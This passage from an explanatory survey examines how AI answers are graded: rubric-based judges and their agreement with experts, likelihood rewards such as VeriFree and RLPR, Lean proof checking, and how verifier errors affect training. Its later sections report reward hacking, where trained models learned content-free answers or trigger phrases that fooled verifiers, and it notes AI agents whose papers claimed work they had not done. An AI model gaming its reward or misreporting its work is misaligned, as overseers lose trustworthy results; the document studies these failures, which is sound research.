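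Both results favour splitting a criterion into two yes-or-no criteria over grading it in levels. Partial credit made little difference to Sharma and colleagues' overall results, raising the three systems' scores by six to eight points without changing their order.

The wording of the criteria also affects agreement. Adding a few short examples in brackets to each criterion raised one judge's macro F1 by one to three points. When a language model rewrote the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, macro F1 fell by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is hardly better than guessing. The rewriting had probably changed what some of the criteria required, so the judge and the experts were applying different criteria.

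### When experts disagree with each other

Two benchmark papers also measured how well experts agree with each other. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had pairs of legal or financial professionals grade two models' responses to 101 tasks. For *PanCanBench*, Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) had two doctors training as cancer specialists use 424 criteria to grade responses to 40 real questions from pancreatic cancer patients and their families.

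| Benchmark | Judge | Kappa, judge and expert | Kappa, two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| PRBench | o4-mini | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| PRBench | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| PanCanBench | GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Most of the judges agreed with an expert about as well as another expert did. But the kappa between experts was 0.59, which makes their verdicts a noisy standard, so this result doesn't show that the judges are as good as experts.

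A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose every criterion has a right verdict, responses meet half of the criteria, each expert gets a share e of the verdicts wrong, and the judge gets a share j wrong. If all these errors are independent, then

kappa between two experts = (1 − 2e)²

kappa between judge and expert = (1 − 2e)(1 − 2j)

The PRBench experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59, which implies that each was wrong on about 12% of the criteria. A judge that made no mistakes would therefore have a kappa of only 0.77 with either expert. The kappa of 0.60 measured between o4-mini and the experts implies that the model was wrong on about 11% of the criteria, close to the experts' own error rate.

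The model fails if the judge and the experts make the same mistakes, for instance by crediting any answer that sounds confident. Their agreement would then overstate how often they are right. It also fails if some criteria are too vague to have a right verdict. Better judges wouldn't fix this, and the developer would have to rewrite the criteria. To show that a judge is more accurate than a single expert, researchers need to compare both with a better standard, such as verdicts that several experts agreed on after discussion.

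### Judges that are stricter than experts

A judge and an expert can also disagree because they have different ideas of what it takes to meet a criterion. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) report a clear case in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They had a language model read published papers and extract from each a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan to reach it. They then trained another model to write plans that score well on such criteria. For each of 100 machine-learning goals, three experts graded a plan the second model wrote before this training and one it wrote afterward. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the same plans.

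Each judge agreed with the majority of experts 89% to 98% of the time when that majority said a plan failed a criterion, but only 22% to 49% of the time when it said the plan met the criterion.

The published percentages imply that, by majority vote, the experts accepted about 84% of the criteria for the trained model's plans, while the judges accepted about 30%. For the original model's plans, the figures were 78% and 25%. Both groups scored the trained model about five or six points higher, but the judges' scores were only about a third of the experts'.

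The grading instructions probably explain much of this gap. The judges could count a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, which required it, among other things, to be specific, well justified and no more costly than necessary. The experts tended to accept a criterion if the plan addressed it at all, even imperfectly. Neither standard is obviously wrong, but readers need to know which one the grader applied to interpret a score of 30%.

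In Deng and colleagues' study, by contrast, the judge was generally more lenient than the human graders and often labelled irrelevant answers as partially correct. A rubric therefore doesn't determine how strict a judge will be.

### From single criteria to a total score

A kappa of 0.6 on single criteria may be good enough if the benchmark reports only total scores, because random errors partly cancel out. If a judge gets 11% of its verdicts wrong at random, the errors typically shift the score by about 6 points on a rubric with 26 equally weighted criteria, and by about 16 points on one with four. Averaging over many questions reduces this variation further, but it doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient.

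When a response has to meet every criterion, a judge can be consistent on individual criteria but inconsistent in its overall grades. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a benchmark where AI agents write follow-ups to scientific papers. Two AI judges each graded the same 52 submissions four times. On the criteria specific to each research project, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict in all four runs 95% of the time, compared with 90% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Yet Claude's overall grade was the same in all four runs for only 58% of submissions, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. It seems that Claude's inconsistent verdicts were more often on criteria that decided the overall grade, while GPT-6 Astra's were more often on submissions that had already failed for other reasons.

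### Do the criteria capture what matters?

Experts can easily check whether a criterion belongs in a rubric. Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the verdicts on whether PRBench's criteria were valid, and Goel and colleagues' annotators judged 84% of the model-extracted criteria to be at least necessary for a good plan. These figures don't show whether the rubrics are missing any criteria.

Lee, Kim and colleagues tested whether rubrics omit points that experts raise. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 directions for extending their own published or forthcoming papers and stated what a successful follow-up would have to show. An AI agent turned these conditions into rubrics, which the scientists edited before seeing any submissions. Each scientist then read three anonymous AI-written follow-ups and answered three open questions about them. The team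 split the answers into separate criticisms, looked for a criterion that covered each one, and checked whether the judge's verdict on that criterion matched the scientist's. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What the scientist was judging | Criticisms | Covered by a criterion | Covered, and the judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met the goal of the follow-up | 41 | 41 (100%) | 41 (100%) |
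| The paper's major weaknesses | 133 | 125 (94%) | 104 (78%) |
| Its scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 (75%) | 35 (48%) |

The perfect result in the first row is less impressive than it looks. The scientists judged the papers against conditions they had set themselves. None of the benchmark's 135 submissions passed all the project-specific criteria, so a judge that rejected everything might have matched the scientists almost as well. The test also starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it can't show how often the judge faulted a paper for something the scientists thought was fine.

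The fall across the three rows is more informative. A rubric can check conditions a scientist can state in advance, but fewer than half of the comments on quality and impact led to a criterion that the judge and the scientist agreed on. Coverage was worst for the papers that drew the most comments. One scientist complained that the papers didn't tell a story or guide the reader through the findings, and it's hard to see how a yes-or-no criterion could capture that.

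Models also judge research poorly without a reference. In Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026), the best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Human agreement was an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol did little better than guessing, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Rubric scores can still agree with experts' preferences between whole answers. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts preferred the plans of the model trained on rubrics in 70% of comparisons. They thought those plans would lead to better results, but considered them more feasible only 36% of the time, because the plans had become more complicated. The grading guidelines mentioned unnecessary cost and complexity, but the model that graded plans during training was bad at detecting them.

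### Errors that no criterion covers

A response can meet every criterion and still contain a serious mistake that nobody predicted. When Zhao and colleagues scored 22 models on PanCanBench, OpenAI's o3 came first with 82.3%, but its responses contained factual errors more often than those of other OpenAI models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, described the chemotherapy drug Abraxane as a targeted therapy, which is a different kind of treatment. Criteria about what a good answer should include wouldn't catch this mistake.

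A separate fact check can catch false claims that a rubric misses, although it can't detect important omissions. Zhao and colleagues had a model break each response into single claims, then had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check every claim using web searches. They counted a claim as false only if both models rejected it. On 100 responses that people had also checked, this method had a false-positive rate of 5.8% and a false-negative rate of 3.2%. The share of responses with at least one error ranged from 6.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 53.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

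Developers can also add criteria as they discover what is missing. Lee, Kim and colleagues suggest turning the scientists' criticisms into new criteria. This should work well for recurring mistakes, but scores from before and after a rubric change are not comparable unless the developer regrades the old responses.

### Credit for mentioning a point

Checking that an answer mentions something is easier than judging whether its explanation makes sense. Goel and colleagues' three judges agreed fairly well with each other on whether a plan covered everything a criterion asked for, with kappas of about 0.57 to 0.63. They agreed much less on whether the plan justified its choices or overlooked a flaw, with kappas of about 0.20 to 0.35.

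*Into the Unknown* gives an example from materials science, in which an AI-written paper proposed a new way to model the forces between atoms. Two criteria were whether the paper based its method on earlier research and whether it engaged with that research properly. The judge gave it credit for both because it compared its method with several existing ones. The scientist agreed that the paper made these comparisons, but objected that they only summarised earlier work and didn't explain why the new method took the form it did.

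A judge with a reference answer may credit a student with an explanation the student never gave. When Deng and colleagues replaced students' answers with empty phrases such as "solution", the judge rejected more than 90% of them. In some of the remaining cases, it had reconstructed a correct justification from the reference and attributed it to the student.

More demanding criteria solve part of the problem. In the sandbar rubric, the criterion "the sediment settles because the water slows down" requires an answer to state the cause, whereas "mentions sediment and slow water" would accept a list of keywords. A model could still pass by repeating a memorised sentence, but an expert who saw only that sentence couldn't detect this either.

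If the work leaves records, a judge can also compare the answer with them. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had to submit their code and logs, and a separate rubric covered whether their papers matched these records. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed this check, and 68 claimed work that the agents hadn't completed. The quality of an argument can't be compared with anything in this way, and Lee, Kim and colleagues have experts judge it instead of relying on the rubric.

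### Longer answers

A longer report has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the correlation between a report's length and its score was between about 0.24 and 0.28 for the systems from Google and OpenAI, so length accounts for at most about 8% of the variation in scores. Sharma and colleagues point out that the longer reports may have contained more useful information, or the judges may have been biased towards length. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an experiment that changes a report's length but not its content.

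Longer responses don't always score higher. On PRBench's finance questions, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with much shorter responses. The models with the longest responses wrote nearly twice as much as the best-scoring ones.

Criteria with negative weights can discourage padding that the rubric's writer has predicted. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a penalty for discussing a particular section of US tax law when it is irrelevant to the question. A word limit also discourages padding that nobody predicted. Goel and colleagues introduced a 750-word limit after early versions of their model learned to write much longer plans. The model could reason at any length beforehand, but lost marks if the plan exceeded the limit. However, a limit has to suit the question, because a strict one would penalise a response that needs the space.

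### The cost of expert criteria

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per question. At that rate, rubrics for the 545,000 open-ended questions in Dr. SCI would take about 15 million hours. Rubrics for paragraph-length answers should take less time than rubrics for long reports, but even one hour per question would be far too much for most developers.

Rubrics written by models are much cheaper and may be adequate for comparing models. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same guidelines and sample responses that the cancer doctors had used, and asked it to write its own rubrics. Scores under these rubrics were 17.9 points higher on average, but the models' ranking stayed mostly the same. The increase was probably smaller for the best models, since o3 had scored 82.3% under the doctors' rubrics and could gain at most 17.7 points. If so, the model-written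 rubrics would be worst at distinguishing the best models, which are the ones developers most want to compare. They would also make the answers seem more complete to patients than they are.

Experts can save time by editing a model's draft, as the scientists did for *Into the Unknown*, making 112 changes to the task descriptions and rubrics. Sharma and colleagues object that people who start from a draft tend to be anchored by it, so they may correct what is there without noticing what is missing. For PanCanBench, two doctors independently drafted criteria for each question before models clarified the wording and merged the two lists. A third doctor then decided which criteria to keep and how many points each was worth. Having doctors write the first drafts reduces the risk of anchoring, but it takes three doctors' time for every question.

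## Can the comparison be avoided altogether?

Judge models, trained verifiers and rubrics all need a model to read and interpret a long answer. Developers can avoid this by asking only questions whose answers a simple program can check. In training, they can also ignore the response's final answer and measure how likely its reasoning makes the reference answer. In mathematics, they can ask for a formal proof and verify it with a proof checker.

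### Asking only what a program can check

Luong and colleagues say that FrontierMath accepts only numbers and other answers that SymPy can represent, and they object that this limits which problems a benchmark can include. Their own set of 400 olympiad problems allows more formats, but they still chose problems with short answers. As a result, the set's geometry questions lean heavily towards calculating angles and lengths, although many olympiad problems require a proof.

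A test of short answers may also rank models differently from a test of full solutions. Luong and colleagues gave several 2025 models the short-answer problems and a separate set of 30 easier proof problems, which experts marked:

| Model | Short answers | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% |

Of these four, Grok 4 came first on short answers and last on proofs. The two sets contain different problems, and with only 30 proofs, some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, a model could get credit for a lucky guess only on the short-answer problems.

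Multiple choice is even easier to check, but the options give away information. If a question asks which function solves a differential equation, a model can check each option by substituting it into the equation instead of solving it. Aggarwal and colleagues found that scores on SuperGPQA questions with mathematical answers fell by 10–20% when they removed the options. Lucky guesses explain only part of this fall, since with ten options, a model that can solve 60% of the questions unaided would gain about four points by guessing the rest. Some of the fall may come from the grading, because a judge model can reject correct open-ended answers.

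Restricting the format of an explanation usually means asking a different question. A multiple-choice version of the sandbar question could test whether a model can identify that slow water drops its sediment, but not whether it would produce this point on its own or could connect it with the flat land and the tides.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training reward called VeriFree, which keeps the reference answer but drops the verifier. VeriFree starts from ordinary training with exact matching, in which the model reads a question x, then writes reasoning z and a final answer y. The model receives a reward of 1 if y is identical to the reference answer y\* and 0 otherwise.

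Even after the reasoning is fixed, the final answer is partly random, because a language model draws each token from a probability distribution. The average reward for a piece of reasoning is therefore a sum over every answer the model might draw:

average reward = Σ P(y | x, z) · [y = y\*] = P(y\* | x, z)

The square bracket is 1 if the two strings match and 0 if they don't, so only the term for the reference remains. The training program can therefore compute the same average without sampling an answer. It cuts the response off after the reasoning, appends the reference, and uses a single pass of the model to get the probability of each token in the reference. The product of these probabilities is the average.

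Suppose the model has a 0.7 probability of producing the reference answer. Exact matching would give a reward of 1 in 70% of draws and 0 in the others, whereas VeriFree gives 0.7 every time. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree's rewards are less noisy, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting training updates are never more variable than those from exact matching.

The two rewards are equal on average only if exactly one string counts as correct. Suppose the reference is `\frac{8}{5}`, and after some sound reasoning the model has a 50% chance of writing 1.6, a 30% chance of writing `\frac{8}{5}` and a 20% chance of making a mistake. A verifier that accepted both forms would give an average reward of 0.8, but VeriFree gives 0.3.

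This loss does less harm than it seems to, because training compares responses to the same question with one another, and a habit of writing decimals lowers the reward of all of them. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent forms of the references to a set of mathematics problems, a small model improved only slightly. A prose answer can be worded in far more equivalent ways, though, and the reasoning affects which wording the model is likely to use.

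The main experiments used about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 67.2% after VeriFree training and 65.9% after training with a small trained verifier. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the scores were 46.9% and 47.0%. VeriFree training worked about as well as training with the verifier, without running a second model.

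However, it can't replace a verifier in a benchmark. The reward doesn't depend on the answer the model would have given, and one model's probabilities aren't comparable with another's.

### Long references

Multiplying probabilities works badly when the reference is long. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole text is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so the model gets almost no reward even though it predicts every token well. A small change in the probability of one unlikely token also has a large effect on the product. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, where raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large.

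RLPR uses the mean of the token probabilities instead of the product. For the 100-token reference the mean is 0.9, and in the three-token example it rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues also subtract the mean the model gets without reasoning, which leaves roughly the improvement due to reasoning. They do this because some references are easy to predict from the question alone. The boric acid reference, for instance, mostly repeats the question.

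In their experiments, a model trained with the mean scored 55.4% on TheoremQA, a benchmark about applying theorems, but only 33.5% when trained with the product.

Taking the mean also has a drawback. The table shows both rewards for the catalyst sentence from earlier, "The reaction rate increases because the catalyst lowers the activation energy", using invented probabilities and one token per word. Most words get 0.9. The exceptions are "lowers", which gets 0.01 after the wrong reasoning, and "increases", "lowers" and "activation", which get 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2 after the reasoning about energy barriers.

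| What the reasoning concludes | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The right explanation, in the reference's words | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| The right explanation, in terms of energy barriers and collisions | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| The catalyst raises the activation energy | 0.003 | 0.82 |

Both rewards penalise the correct paraphrase, because they measure how well the reasoning predicts one wording. The mean ranks the paraphrase below the wrong explanation. Like token F1, the mean gives every token equal weight, so one decisive word counts for an eleventh of the score. Subtracting the no-reasoning mean doesn't change the ranking, since it lowers all three scores by the same amount.

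Yu and colleagues tested how often such misorderings happen. They sampled eight responses to each question, had people label them, and kept 50 general questions and 50 mathematics questions that had both correct and incorrect responses. They calculated the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a correct response scores higher than an incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5. On the general questions, a rule-based checker reached 0.61 and a trained verifier 0.69. Yu and colleagues report that their own reward scored at least 20% higher than the trained verifier, which is about 0.9 if that means percentage points.

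For a verifier that outputs only yes or no, the ROC-AUC is ½ + (r − f)/2, where r is its recall and f its false-positive rate. A score of 0.61 therefore means r − f is only 0.22. If the rules accepted almost no wrong answers, they accepted fewer than a quarter of the correct ones. RLPR's advantage here is large, but the test had only 50 questions. The questions came from WebInstruct, and Aggarwal and colleagues point out that the answers in training sets of this kind are mostly numbers, option letters and short phrases.

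The results are much less encouraging for long references. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on about 50,000 problems whose references are written proofs. They also tested the logarithm of the reference's probability as a reward. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so a very unlikely reference still produces a usable signal. The table shows their results for Llama 3.2 3B. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the reference, and a perfect prediction gives 1.

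| Training | Perplexity | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 |
| Probability of the whole reference, as in VeriFree | 3.62 | 470 |
| Mean token probability, as in RLPR | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 |
| Ordinary training on the references, with no reasoning | 3.04 | 5 |

The model learned nothing from VeriFree's reward, as expected from the arithmetic. The other two rewards improved its predictions but also made it stop reasoning (the few remaining tokens are mostly formatting), and it ended up no better than a model trained simply to reproduce the references. Before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-probability, which may be why the reasoning started to get shorter. Penalising short responses kept the reasoning long but made the predictions worse.

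Another likely reason is that many words in a long text can be predicted from the words before them. After "the catalyst lowers the activation", the word "energy" is almost certain regardless of the reasoning, so the reasoning can barely raise its probability.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a related reward eventually beat ordinary training on long answers, after training for about ten times as long, so the problem may not be permanent. Other methods try to compensate for it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes NOVER, a reward based on perplexity with a correction that favours longer reasoning. *GeneralThinker* (2026) adds the log-probability to a verifier's verdict, which distinguishes responses more finely but requires a verifier again.

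All of these methods also depend on the reference being right. If it is wrong, they reward whatever reasoning makes the mistake more likely.

### Letting a proof checker decide

Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a mathematical claim together with its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from axioms, definitions and results already proved. The kernel needs no reference proof, so a correct proof passes even if it differs from the textbook's. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, notes in *Lean* that other programs can check an exported proof independently, which reduces the risk from a bug in the kernel.

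The claim usually starts out in ordinary language and has to be translated. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how the company Axiom does this. Researchers give its model a problem in words. The model translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof, which a separate checker verifies. Mathematicians then write an explanation to go with the proof.

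The kernel can check that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original question. Small translation errors can change the meaning. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean, for example, never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. A translator who forgets this may turn a true claim into a false, unprovable one. The opposite error is to write conditions that nothing satisfies, such as requiring a number to be both above 5 and below 3. Any conclusion follows from such conditions, so Lean will accept a proof of a few lines.

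These errors are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks that reported 4,833 flaws, including conditions that nothing satisfies and statements that are impossible to prove. They also cite a system that checks models' answers by translating them into formal statements and trying to prove them. Its precision was only 84.5%, compared with at least 99% for rule-based checkers on mathematics. Since a sound kernel doesn't accept invalid proofs, most of the wrong acceptances presumably came from the translation. Such a system can also miss correct answers because it may fail to prove them.

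The mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 and announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* show how far this method has spread. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The three papers that OpenAI soon withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

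But Lean code attached to a paper isn't always a proof of the paper's main result. Xena, quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper is meant to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. To rely on the code, a reader still has to compare the formal statement with the paper's, though that is far less work than checking the proof.

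### Models that judge written proofs

A judge model can read a proof in ordinary language, so the proof needs no translation, but the model's verdict is not guaranteed to be correct. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, tested how well models judge proofs, using 888 that other models had written for university-level problems. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from slips that a small correction would fix. The last column of the table counts only rejections with a sound explanation of what is wrong with the proof.

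| Judge model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of them. The paper's main result, a best score of 65.1, combines the first and last columns, so it understates how often the plain verdicts were right. The proofs were also harder to judge than most, because Kong and colleagues kept only those on which another model's verdicts varied. Newer models may do better.

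Kong and colleagues then trained their own verifier and ran it eight times on every proof, accepting the proof only if it passed every time. If each run has a 30% chance of detecting a fatal error and the runs are independent, at least one of the eight will detect it 94% of the time. But if each run also has a 5% chance of rejecting a valid proof, only 66% of valid proofs are accepted. In practice the runs tend to produce the same mistakes, so both effects are smaller.

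### Why most of science has no such route

A proof shows what follows from its assumptions, but in science the assumptions are often in doubt. A proof checker couldn't settle the answer to the black hole question from Dr. SCI, even though the question is close to pure mathematics. The reference answer of 1/12 comes from applying Newton's formula for orbital energy at the innermost stable orbit, while general relativity gives about 0.057 for a black hole that doesn't spin. Lean could verify both derivations, but it couldn't determine which theory the question calls for.

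Much of theoretical physics also lacks the definitions that a formal proof would build on. In February 2026, a contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) discussed a physics formula that GPT-5.2 Pro had conjectured and another OpenAI model had proved. The contributor suspected that the proof, if it was in Lean, needed a lot more than what is in mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

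Better libraries wouldn't be enough to formalize most explanations in biology, chemistry or geology. Scientists infer from fossils that archosaurs had air-filled bones, and they know from measurements that the Yangtze carries a lot of sediment. A formal version would have to assume such facts, even though they are most of what the answer is supposed to supply.

Some scientific answers must meet a condition that a program can test. For instance, folding software can check whether a proposed RNA sequence takes the required shape. The result is only as reliable as the software's model of how RNA folds.

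## What happens when these checks are used to train models?

When a verifier supplies the reward in training, each verdict changes the model and therefore the responses the verifier grades next. A judge model might wrongly accept one response in a thousand because it contains an odd phrase. Nobody would notice this in a benchmark, but in training the accepted response earns a reward, so the model becomes slightly more likely to use the phrase again, and every repetition earns another reward. A few hundred steps later, most of its responses may contain the phrase, which researchers call reward hacking.

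When a checker wrongly rejects answers, training on its verdicts also changes the model, though often harmlessly. According to Gupta and Joshi, models have learned to box their answers to pass the Math-Verify checker. In an artificial test, a model switched to Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

### How random errors weaken the learning signal

The effect of a verifier's errors is easiest to calculate when they are random, so that nothing about a response except its correctness affects its chance of acceptance. Let r be the verifier's recall, f its false-positive rate, and p the model's chance of answering a question correctly. The average reward for that question is p·r + (1 − p)·f, the same expression as for a benchmark score. Training encourages or discourages each response according to how far its reward is above or below this average, a difference known as its advantage.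 On average, the advantages are

correct response: r − [p·r + (1 − p)·f] = (1 − p)·(r − f)

incorrect response: f − [p·r + (1 − p)·f] = −p·(r − f)

A perfect verifier has r = 1 and f = 0, which gives 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply both advantages by the same factor:

J = r − f = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often. It is negative if the verifier accepts incorrect responses more often than correct ones.

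Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled mathematically how this affects a whole training run. In their model, incorrect responses gradually die out whenever J is above zero, and errors in the verdicts only slow this down. When J is zero, the language model drifts, and when J is below zero, incorrect responses take over. They then trained a small Qwen model to write Python programs and added artificial errors to the verdicts. As predicted, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

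Real training runs stop after a fixed time, so slower learning usually means a worse model. In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, the model scored 20.8 when the checks used in training had no errors. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. So even random false positives may do a little more harm than J suggests.

### Why the verifier with the higher J can be the worse reward

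Consider two invented verifiers for science questions:

| | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Judge model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

By this measure, the judge gives a learning signal about 1.8 times as strong. The ratio is a little smaller under GRPO, a widely used training method that also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It is about 1.6 if half the responses are correct.

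But J doesn't depend on which incorrect responses the verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier accepts any response that contains a certain phrase, and one in ten incorrect responses contains it. That alone would produce the false-positive rate of 0.10. A response with the phrase always earns 1, whereas a correct response without it occasionally earns 0, so the model does best by using the phrase every time. Once it does, the verifier accepts every response, so its recall and false-positive rate are both 1, J is 0, and the reward no longer favours correct answers.

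The rule-based checker rejects more than half of the correct responses, and the model learns nothing from a question if the checker rejects every response in the group. But the checker rewards only 1% of incorrect responses, so the model has much less to exploit unless it can learn to produce the kinds of incorrect responses that the checker accepts.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by planting specific errors in an otherwise accurate checker for simple tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that the trained model reached 85.6% accuracy with correct rewards. One planted false positive reduced that to 0.6%, and another reduced it to 64.3%. The model did not exploit a third, which worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the model produced whatever triggered the error before training, and on how much extra reward this earned. Neither the overall error rate nor J measures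 these two factors.

A comparison of real verifiers is less clear-cut, because the one with the higher J produced the lower-scoring model. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested several verifiers on 750 responses to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check. Math-Verify, which is rule-based, had a recall of 38.6% and a false-positive rate of 1.6%, so its J was 0.37. A reward model, which scores a response without seeing the reference answer, had a J of 0.51 at the best of the four thresholds tried. On hard-to-check test problems, the model trained with the rules scored 57.1 and the one trained with the reward model scored 54.6.

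The check with the lower J seems to have produced the better model here, but a different implementation of Math-Verify had a J of 0.68 on the same responses, and the paper's description of the training setup could fit either version. The training also used the reward model's full range of scores instead of a threshold.

Combining the two worked much better, with a score of 66.3. The rule-based verdict placed each response in a lower or an upper band of rewards, and the reward model ranked the responses within each band. As long as the bands don't overlap, a response that the rules reject can't get a higher reward than one they accept. The ranking also lets the model being trained learn from questions where the rules reject every response.

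### Better accuracy and worse training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on fixed responses and then used them in training. For the fixed test, GPT-4o labeled 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. Its labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.93 on a sample of 1,000 that also included general science.

Gupta and Joshi took the precision of at least 99% and the recall ranges they give for rule-based checkers from this study. The study's headline recall of 86% on mathematics is the average for the simplest checker, which mostly matches strings. Math-Verify averaged 93% on mathematics, but its recall on general science questions was 47%.

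Math-Verify's recall also fell when stronger models wrote the responses. According to Huang and colleagues, this is because only the stronger models solve the harder problems, which have more complex answers. A checker's recall may therefore fall during training as the model improves.

They then trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 with different verifiers. When the verifier was a language model, it ran as a second stage after Math-Verify. Each mathematics column gives the average score over six benchmarks after training on one of two datasets, and the science column gives the score on GPQA Diamond. All figures for trained models come from the best checkpoint of each run.

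| Verifier | Mathematics, DeepScaleR | Mathematics, Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Math-Verify, then a small general model | 57.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Math-Verify, then another team's trained verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Math-Verify, then Huang and colleagues' own trained verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

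Adding the small general model to the rules raised scores by 2.3 points but made training take 25.7% longer. Training longer with the rules alone didn't close the gap. Gupta and Joshi report a similar gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points from TinyV's second-stage verifier. The 3.6-point gain in science is less certain, because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions.

Huang and colleagues tried to improve the small general model by fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. On the mathematics responses that Math-Verify had not accepted, the fine-tuning raised its average recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

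The verifier did worse in training. After about 450 steps the reward suddenly rose, but GPT-4o's verdicts on a sample of responses from each checkpoint diverged from the verifier's and then became much less favorable. The model had learned to give answers with no content, which the verifier accepted. The model's benchmark accuracy collapsed, but the table doesn't show this because its 55.6 comes from the best checkpoint. The same verifier was exploited after about 400 steps on the other mathematics dataset and about 200 on science.

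To see how common the weakness is, Huang and colleagues gave a range of verifiers 13 kinds of worthless answer. Some small models specialised in mathematics accepted one kind more than 60% of the time. Larger general models were usually harder to fool, though one with 32 billion parameters still accepted one kind about a sixth of the time. The small general model from the table accepted several kinds more than 20% of the time, but the model in training never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that a stronger model would have. Such a test can therefore show that a verifier has a weakness, but not whether a model will exploit it in a particular training run.

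xVerify, which gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, accepted almost none of the worthless answers. When it served as the second stage in a further training run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers of this type, partly because a misleading response can steer a verifier's reasoning before it reaches a verdict. That is plausible, but the two direct verifiers they tested come from one team and one set of training data, which might explain the resistance equally well. Other tests found that the larger xVerify-8B missed nearly half of the correct mathematics answers. A developer may have to accept some missed answers in exchange for a verifier that is harder to exploit.

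### Rewards for open-ended science questions

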